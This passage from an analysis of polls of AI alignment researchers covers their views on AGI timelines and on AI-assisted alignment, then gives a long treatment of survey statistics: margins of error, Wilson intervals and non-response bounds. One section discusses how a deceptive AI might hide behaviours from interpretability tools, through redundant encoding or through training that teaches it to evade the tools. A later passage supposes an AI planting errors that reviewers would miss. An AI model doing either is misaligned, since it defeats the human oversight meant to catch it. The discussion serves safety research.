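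Cautious guessing can't explain these two errors, though it explained part of the NLP researchers' overestimate of support for scaling. It pulls predictions towards the middle but not past it, and here the predictions and the actual answers were on opposite sides of the middle. By contrast, more than 55% of respondents wanted alignment to become more multidisciplinary, while the predicted response was lukewarm, as cautious guessing would produce.

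The difference may arise because researchers can see which projects their colleagues choose and which ones receive funding, while beliefs about timelines are less visible. People who expect AGI soon have a more urgent message and probably write about it more often, so their view may seem more common than it is. The survey's respondents may also have been less worried about imminent AGI than the field as a whole, in which case their predictions could have been right about the field.

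The wording of two statements may explain the other error. One was "Advancing AI capabilities and doing alignment research are mutually exclusive goals." The other was that researchers should not do alignment work with "some probability" of also advancing capabilities. Almost any useful discovery about how models work has some probability of making them more capable, so even a cautious researcher might reject such a strict rule. When respondents predicted their colleagues' answers, they may have thought of the general worry about speeding up AI instead of the exact rule. Berg and colleagues offer another explanation, that respondents think capabilities are already advancing so fast that alignment research adds little to their pace. That would fit with support for a pause, but the survey did not test it.

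Most respondents did not expect AGI before 2029, so their pessimism about whether the field is on track can't have come only from thinking that time had nearly run out. Berg and colleagues suggest that respondents felt they had more than five years, but this is less clear. A researcher who gives AGI a 40% chance of arriving within five years does not expect it by then, but has good reason to prepare for it.

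### Whether a deceptive AI could hide

Mechanistic interpretability tries to work out what a network is computing from the activity of its parts. Much of its appeal comes from the hope that an AI that can lie in its answers might not be able to disguise the computations that produce them. CaML's July 2026 poll included the statement that deceptive AIs "will be able to hide unwanted behaviours from mechanistic interpretability tools". The statement's examples include encoding a behaviour redundantly along several pathways or in a form that the tools don't capture.

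On the Effective Altruism Forum, 84% of voters agreed. The 14 panellists, who had answered earlier and in private, averaged +0.4 on a scale from −5 to +5, with a standard deviation of 2.6. CaML concludes that the panel was more evenly split than the voters.

The two results use different measures, however, so the gap may be smaller than it looks. Suppose ten panellists had answered +2, two −3 and two −4. The average would be +0.4 and the standard deviation 2.6, as in the real poll, but 71% of the panel would have agreed. The groups also saw slightly different polls, because CaML added clarifications for the public vote after hearing from the panel.

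It is also unclear whether the panel knew more about this subject than the voters. At least three of the 14 panellists are affiliated with organisations that work on animal welfare or suffering: Oscar Horta of Animal Ethics, Max Taylor of Animal Charity Evaluators and Tobias Baumann of the Center for Reducing Suffering. CaML acknowledges that the panel is probably more interested in these subjects than alignment researchers in general are. At least one panellist, Raphael Sarfati, works at Goodfire, which specialises in interpretability. The panel's interests probably had more effect on its responses to other statements. For example, it leaned towards the view that an extra dollar does more good in s-risk work than in existential-risk work (+1.2), while the voters leaned against it (−1.2).

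The panellists' comments are more informative than their average. One thought AI systems would succeed in hiding only if developers applied strong training pressure or gave them great influence over training, for example by letting them train their successors. This panellist did not expect interpretability to be especially difficult if developers took reasonable precautions. Another expected a cat-and-mouse contest in which both sides keep improving.

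Yudkowsky's list also includes the idea of training pressure. Suppose developers use an interpretability tool to detect bad thoughts and train the model until the tool no longer finds any. The model may have stopped having such thoughts or learned to represent them in a way the tool misses. Training rewards both outcomes equally. One DeepMind respondent in 2022 called this an "important point to be careful about". Another objected that Yudkowsky made the bad outcome sound certain when nobody knows which one to expect, and a third was unsure how much of a problem this would be in practice.

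Much of the disagreement about hiding therefore depends on how developers will use the tools. If developers use them only to examine finished models, training does not directly teach a model to evade the tools. But a laboratory under commercial pressure may be tempted to train away whatever it finds with them. Someone who voted "agree" might therefore expect developers to be careless rather than AI to be unusually cunning.

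### How well alignment is going, and whether AI can do the rest

Attendees of the February 2026 summit disagreed about how well current models behave. Those who believed developers had largely dealt with the worrying signs thought alignment might be solvable. Others thought the same faults would threaten humanity's survival in much more capable systems. The organisers' published results don't give the number of people who held each view.

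The organisers also asked attendees to choose up to three areas in which the field should invest significantly more. Only 15% chose technical AI safety research, which came tenth of 14 options, well behind advocacy and policy. This doesn't show whether attendees were optimistic about alignment, because an attendee might pass over technical research because it is going well, because it already has enough money, or because she thinks researchers cannot succeed unless governments slow AI down. One attendee wanted a slowdown or pause to be listed as a separate option and to receive much more money, because the alternatives seemed so fragile.

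At the summit, critics of using AI for alignment research questioned whether the plan differed from building a superintelligence and hoping for the best. Supporters and critics may both expect AI to do much of the work, but they disagree about whether AI would improve safety faster than capabilities.

Some evidence supports the optimists. Greenblatt told Transformer that basic methods of scalable oversight had worked better than he expected, though researchers had put less effort into them than he had hoped. Respondents to AE Studio's survey were less enthusiastic about scalable oversight and preferred evaluations, interpretability and practical work on existing models. They answered in early 2024, when AI could do much less research than it can now, so their preferences may no longer reflect the field's.

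The plan depends on Leike's claim that people can judge research more easily than they can produce it. Two DeepMind respondents rejected Yudkowsky's opposing claim, that no output people can check is powerful enough to save the world, and one gave the same reason as Leike. But the team largely agreed that developers have no reliable way to calculate whether an output is aligned. Both views can be true if researchers check the steps of the work instead of its final effects. People can often follow an experiment or a proof that they couldn't have devised. It would be much harder to check an AI's assurance that its successor has no hidden goals, because a mistake might appear only after the successor was in use.

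Researchers could test part of Leike's claim by planting errors in AI-written alignment research and measuring how many errors human reviewers find, with and without help from other models. If reviewers kept finding nearly all the errors as the research became more advanced, the plan would look much stronger. The experiment would be less informative about errors that a deceptive AI chose because it expected reviewers to miss them.

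## What small and self-selected samples can support

Most polls of alignment researchers have had fewer than 130 respondents, and even the NLP Community Metasurvey reached only about 5% of its target population. Results like these are affected by random error, the chance variation between samples from the same population, which shrinks as the sample grows. They are also affected by bias, which arises when the people who answer differ systematically from those who don't, and asking more people in the same way does not remove it. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, argues that the bigger difficulty is often the problems that would remain even with unlimited respondents, which only better data can reduce.

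### Random error in a percentage

Suppose organisers pick n people at random from a large population, and a share p of them agree with a statement. The usual margin of error is

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n).

The factor 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence, meaning that if organisers repeated the poll many times, about 95% of the intervals from p − margin to p + margin should contain the population's true level of agreement. The margin is largest at 50% agreement, where it is about ±5 percentage points for the 327 NLP researchers, ±13 for the 59 attendees of the February 2026 summit and ±26 for the 14 people on CaML's panel. Halving a margin takes four times as many respondents.

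In the NLP poll, the 17% support for scaling maximalism has a margin of error of about 4 points, so random error can't explain why respondents had predicted 47%. CaML's panel of 14 was too small to show even which way researchers lean on whether deceptive AIs could hide from interpretability tools. The average answer was +0.4, with a standard deviation of 2.6. The margin of error for an average is the standard deviation divided by √n and multiplied by 1.96, or by about 2.16 when n is 14. That comes to ±1.5, so the true average could easily be on either side of zero.

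### Intervals for very small groups

The usual margin-of-error formula works badly for small samples and for shares near 0% or 100%. None of the seven safety researchers in Severin Field's survey agreed that people can always turn off AIs that behave badly. Because p = 0, the formula gives a margin of error of zero, which wrongly implies that seven answers are enough to establish that no safety researcher agrees.

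In *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001) calculated how often the usual 95% interval contains the true share. If the population is evenly split, it does so 95% of the time for a sample of 17, but only 90% of the time for a sample of 18 and 92% for a sample of 40. The rate changes erratically with sample size mainly because the number of people who agree has to be a whole number. For samples of 40 or fewer, Brown and colleagues recommend either of two alternatives, one of which is the Wilson interval.

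The usual method estimates random error from the sample's own share, which may be far from the truth. To find a Wilson interval, one instead takes each possible true share in turn and works out how much random error a sample of that size would have if that share were correct. One keeps the share if the actual result is close enough to it. The shares that remain form an interval with

centre = (p + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n)

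half-width = z / (1 + z²/n) × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²),

where z is 1.96.

In Bensinger's 2021 poll, 11 of 19 researchers at five organisations put the risk from too little technical safety research above 10%. With p = 0.579 and z²/n = 0.202, the 95% Wilson interval has a centre of 0.680/1.202 = 0.566 and a half-width of 0.203, so it runs from about 36% to 77%. The usual formula gives 36% to 80%. The 80% threshold in Bensinger's 2017 prediction of at least 80% is just inside the usual interval and just outside the Wilson interval, so neither result is strong evidence about the prediction.

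A shortcut is to add two people to those who agree and two to those who don't, then apply the usual formula. With this method, 11 of 19 becomes 13 of 23, which again gives 36% to 77%. For the seven safety researchers in Field's survey, the Wilson interval runs from 0% to 35%.

### An interval around a median

When respondents give probabilities, polls usually report the median, and a reader can put a confidence interval around it by counting responses. A randomly chosen respondent has a 50% chance of falling below the population's median, so among 59 such respondents, the number below it behaves like the number of heads in 59 coin tosses.

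If respondents are drawn at random, each is equally likely to fall above or below the population's median, like a fair coin landing heads or tails. In 59 tosses, fewer than 22 heads come up only about 2% of the time, and so do fewer than 22 tails. The population's median should therefore lie between the 22nd and 38th of 59 answers, ranked from lowest to highest, about 96% of the time. For 14 respondents, the corresponding interval runs from the third answer to the twelfth, leaving out only the two lowest and the two highest.

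The summit's organisers reported a median risk estimate of 25% but did not publish the ranked answers behind it. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%, so the 15th and 45th ranked answers were near those values. The confidence interval for the median must fall inside that range and is probably much narrower. The mean of 34% has a margin of error of about 6 points.

### Random sampling and small fields

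All these formulas require a random sample, which none of the polls had. The intervals show how uncertain the results would be if chance alone had decided who answered.

A further correction applies when a sample includes a large part of its population. If everyone in a field answers, no random error is left, however small the field. For n respondents from a population of N, one multiplies the margin by

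√((N − n) / (N − 1)).

For a sample of 44 out of 117 people, the finite population correction is 0.79, which reduces the margin of error at 50% agreement from 15 percentage points to 12. For 327 out of 6,323 people, it is 0.97 and makes almost no difference.

The finite population correction can make a small poll look more precise than it is. It assumes that respondents are a random sample, but the 73 people who did not reply to Bensinger's survey were not left out at random. Some may have thought the questions were badly framed, and others may have been busy. The correction also applies only to conclusions about the 117 people he tried to reach. Generalizing to all safety researchers requires a larger population size (N), which removes most of the gain in precision.

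### How much non-response could hide

Let r be the response rate, a the share of respondents who hold a view and b the share of non-respondents who hold it. The share in the whole population is then

r × a + (1 − r) × b.

A poll gives the response rate, r, and the share of respondents who hold a view, a. The share of nonrespondents who hold it, b, could be anything from 0 to 1. The share of the whole population must therefore lie between r × a and r × a + (1 − r), a range as wide as the proportion of people who didn't answer.

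Suppose 22 of Bensinger's 44 respondents held some view. The share among all 117 recipients could then be anywhere from 19% (22/117), if none of the other 73 held it, to 81% (95/117), if all of them did. For the 17% figure in the NLP poll, the same calculation gives bounds of about 1% and 96%. The NLP calculation counts everyone who didn't complete the survey as a non-respondent, including authors who never heard of it.

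The table compares these worst-case bounds with Wilson intervals, which allow only for random error and leave out the correction for small fields.

| Poll | Result among respondents | Answered | Wilson interval | Worst-case bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | 17% endorsed the claim about scaling | 327 of 6,323 | 13–21% | 1–96% |
| Bensinger | 50% (invented for illustration) | 44 of 117 | 36–64% | 19–81% |
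| August 2020 poll | 69% had lowered their probability for the superintelligence scenario | 75 of 135 | 58–78% | 38–83% |
| Schuett and colleagues | 98% supported third-party audits | 51 of 92 | 90–100% | 54–99% |

The last result is the most robust. If all 51 respondents rated the statement on audits, a small majority of the 92 people invited must have supported them, even if everyone who didn't respond was opposed. Near-unanimous answers from more than half of a list can support a claim about the whole list. The NLP poll had over six times as many respondents, but can't support any such claim without further assumptions.

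Dominitz and Manski (2024), in *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error*, applied this reasoning to an American election poll from the summer of 2024. Among respondents who chose one of the two main candidates, 54.4% preferred Donald Trump, with a conventional margin of 2.5 points. Only 1.4% of the voters whom the pollsters tried to reach had taken part. Dominitz and Manski combine random error and the largest possible bias in a single measure, the total margin of error:

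½ × √(r²/n + (1 − r)²).

The margin of error, including uncertainty from nonresponse, is 49.3 points around an estimate of 50.1% for the election poll, and about 47 points for the NLP poll. Collecting more answers at the same response rate would hardly change either figure, because almost all of the uncertainty comes from the people who didn't answer.

Many researchers find such bounds too wide to be useful. The statistician William Cochran helped propose a worst-case analysis of non-response in 1954 but, according to Manski, later dismissed its results for this reason. Researchers have still started using bounds in other kinds of survey. *Partial Identification of Mean Achievement in ILSA Studies* (2025) applies them to international school tests that some students don't take. *Bounding MrP* (2026) applies them to estimates of local public opinion that rely on incomplete census data, and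 finds the bounds narrow enough to be informative. It also suggests using wide bounds to measure how much a single published figure depends on assumptions.

### Which assumptions narrow the bounds

The 1–96% range for agreement with the claim about scaling assumes that either all 5,996 NLP authors who did not respond rejected the claim or all of them accepted it, and both are hard to believe. If agreement among non-respondents differed from agreement among respondents by at most 10 percentage points, the range for the whole population shrinks to about 8–26%. If the difference could be as large as 20 points, the range is 1–36%.

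Respondents predicted that 47% of all recent authors would endorse the claim. For that to be correct, about 49% of non-respondents would have had to endorse it, nearly three times the share among respondents. This seems unlikely but not impossible.

Anyone who applies a poll's percentage to the whole field without adjustment assumes that respondents and non-respondents agree on average. Manski's "Law of Decreasing Credibility" holds that conclusions become less credible as the assumptions behind them become stronger. Allowing for a 20-point difference between the two groups gives a less precise estimate for the field than allowing for none, but more people will accept it.

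Organisers can look for evidence that respondents and non-respondents differ little in their opinions. People who answer late, or only after a reminder, may resemble those who never answer. If their opinions match those of early respondents, it is more likely that non-respondents' opinions do too. Bensinger made a related comparison, leaving out respondents who gave no affiliation. About 30% of people who received his survey on 3 or 4 May replied, compared with 28% of those who received it between 15 and 17 May, so having less time evidently deterred few people. But he compared response rates, not opinions, and he shuffled the responses before publishing them, so readers can't use their order to check whether late respondents were more worried.

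Bensinger also checked whether his colleagues at MIRI had been more likely to reply than other recipients. They made up 15% of the recipients and 19% of the respondents who gave an affiliation. If no anonymous respondent worked there, MIRI's share of all 44 respondents was 11%. In that case, raising its weight to 15% would increase the mean answer to his second question, about 40%, by less than two points. Inviting so many MIRI staff may have raised the average, but there is little sign that a higher response rate among them did.

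Michael and colleagues could compare their sample with the ACL's membership. Americans were overrepresented, and students made up 35% of respondents but 53% of members. It is unclear how much the shortage of students matters, because the survey targeted recent authors, and students may be less common among them than among members.

Such comparisons can reveal an unbalanced sample, and organisers often respond by giving more weight to groups with too few respondents. Weighting works only if the respondents in each group think like its non-respondents. If American researchers who follow debates on Twitter differ from those who don't, giving all American respondents less weight won't correct for that. Dominitz and Manski show that without any knowledge of non-respondents' views, weighting does not narrow the worst-case bounds. Weighting can also add random error, which is partly why the election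 pollsters' own margin of error was 2.8 points instead of 2.5.

### People who chose to work on AI risk

A poll can mislead even if everyone answers, because readers may apply its results to the wrong population. Suppose 200 of 1,000 AI experts are very worried about catastrophe, and 20% of the worried experts move into safety research but only 2% of the others do. The safety field then has 40 very worried members and 16 others. A poll answered by all 56 would find that 71% are very worried, compared with 20% of the original experts.

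Half of the AI researchers in AI Impacts' 2023 survey gave a risk of 5% or more, as Scientific American reported. Everyone at the 2026 summit did, though the summit's question covered all causes. Journalists who describe the summit's median of 25% as the view of "AI experts" make experts as a whole seem more worried than they are.

A difference of opinion between safety researchers and other machine learning researchers doesn't show which group is right. Safety researchers may have joined the field because they understood the arguments better than their colleagues, or because they were quicker to accept weak ones. A poll of safety researchers can still describe the safety community accurately. It is a better way to learn how members would spend the community's money, or which arguments divide them, than a poll of a random sample of machine learning researchers.

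Some conclusions don't depend on who failed to answer. On Bensinger's first question, individual answers ran from 1.9% to 98%. More replies could not have narrowed that range, so the poll shows that some of the people he contacted disagreed enormously, but not that such disagreement was typical. If all 73 people who didn't reply had answered 20%, the middle half of the 117 answers would all have been 20%.

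### What change a repeated poll could detect

Random error affects both polls in a comparison. If each has 60 respondents and agreement is close to 50%, the margin for the difference between them is

1.96 × √(0.25/60 + 0.25/60),

or about 18 points. Smaller differences could easily be due to chance. Even a real change of exactly 18 points would show up clearly only about half the time, because random error is as likely to reduce the observed change as to increase it. For an 80% chance of detecting a change, it would have to be about 25 points. Before an observed change of 5 points would exceed the margin, each poll would need about 770 respondents.

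A panel, in which the same people answer twice, can detect smaller changes than two separate samples, which may differ because one happens to contain more optimists. In a panel, random error comes only from people who switch sides. If a share s of the 60 panellists switches, the margin of error is roughly 1.96 × √(s/60), so nine switchers give a margin of about 10 points. With so few switchers, it is safer to count them directly. At least eight of the nine would have to move in the same direction, a net change of about 12 points, before chance became an unlikely explanation.

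Convergence is harder to detect than a change in average opinion. At the summit, the standard deviation of risk estimates was 24 points. If answers followed a bell curve, the standard deviation in a second random sample of 59 would have to fall to about 19 before one could be fairly confident that the spread had narrowed. The answers were skewed, so this is only a rough guide. For agreement with a statement, the variance, p(1 − p), hardly changes near an even split. It falls only from 0.25 to 0.24 when agreement rises from 50% to 60%.

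Non-response adds far more uncertainty. Suppose 38% of a fixed list answers each of two polls, and respondents split evenly both times. The share of the whole list holding a given view could still have risen or fallen by as much as 62 points. If sceptics drop out of a panel first, the remaining answers can also look like convergence. *Testing for Restricted Stochastic Dominance under Survey Nonresponse with Panel Data* (2024), which uses poverty in Australia as its example, distinguishes people who miss one round from those who miss both, so that analysts can make different assumptions about each group.

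### A poll that could show convergence

Organisers would first need a list of the population. In NLP they can compile one from published papers. In alignment they would have to write a rule for whom to include and publish it with the results. The rule might cover everyone who has recently written at least two papers on certain topics or who works on a safety team. It should not depend on opinion, so a researcher who studies the arguments for catastrophe and rejects them should be as eligible as one who accepts them.

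A small survey can support stronger conclusions if its organisers invite people at random and concentrate on getting replies. Suppose the organisers of the NLP poll had picked 400 of the 6,323 authors at random and persuaded 80% of them to answer. They would have had 320 respondents, almost as many as in the real survey, but the total margin of error would have been about 10 points instead of 47. If 17% of those respondents had endorsed the claim about scaling, the worst-case bounds would have been 14% and 34%, before allowing for random error. That would have been strong evidence that fewer than 47% of the field agreed.

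A response rate of 80% would be hard to achieve. Even the August 2020 poll, which did better than most, reached only 56%. If half of a sample replies, organisers can instead choose some of the remaining people at random and try much harder to reach them, with phone calls and larger payments. If 80% of this smaller group responds, those who answer can represent 80% of the original non-respondents, leaving only a tenth of the whole sample unrepresented. In a field of a few hundred people, organisers should invite everyone and follow up in the same way.

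Each wave would use the same questions, definitions and answer formats. Half of the respondents could come from the previous wave and half from a new random sample. The returning respondents' answers would show whether individuals had changed their minds, and the new sample would include people who had joined the field since then.

Organisers should also announce beforehand which questions and which measure of spread they will use to judge convergence. If they compared 15 unrelated statements at the usual 95% confidence level, they would have a 54% chance of finding at least one apparent change even if nobody's opinion had changed.

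Finally, organisers should publish the individual answers, as Bensinger did, so that others can test different assumptions. Each respondent would need a permanent code in place of a name so that readers could follow people from one wave to the next. In a field this small, an employer, a type of work and an unusual answer may be enough to identify someone, so organisers may have to group employers together or give the full data only to researchers who agree to keep it confidential.
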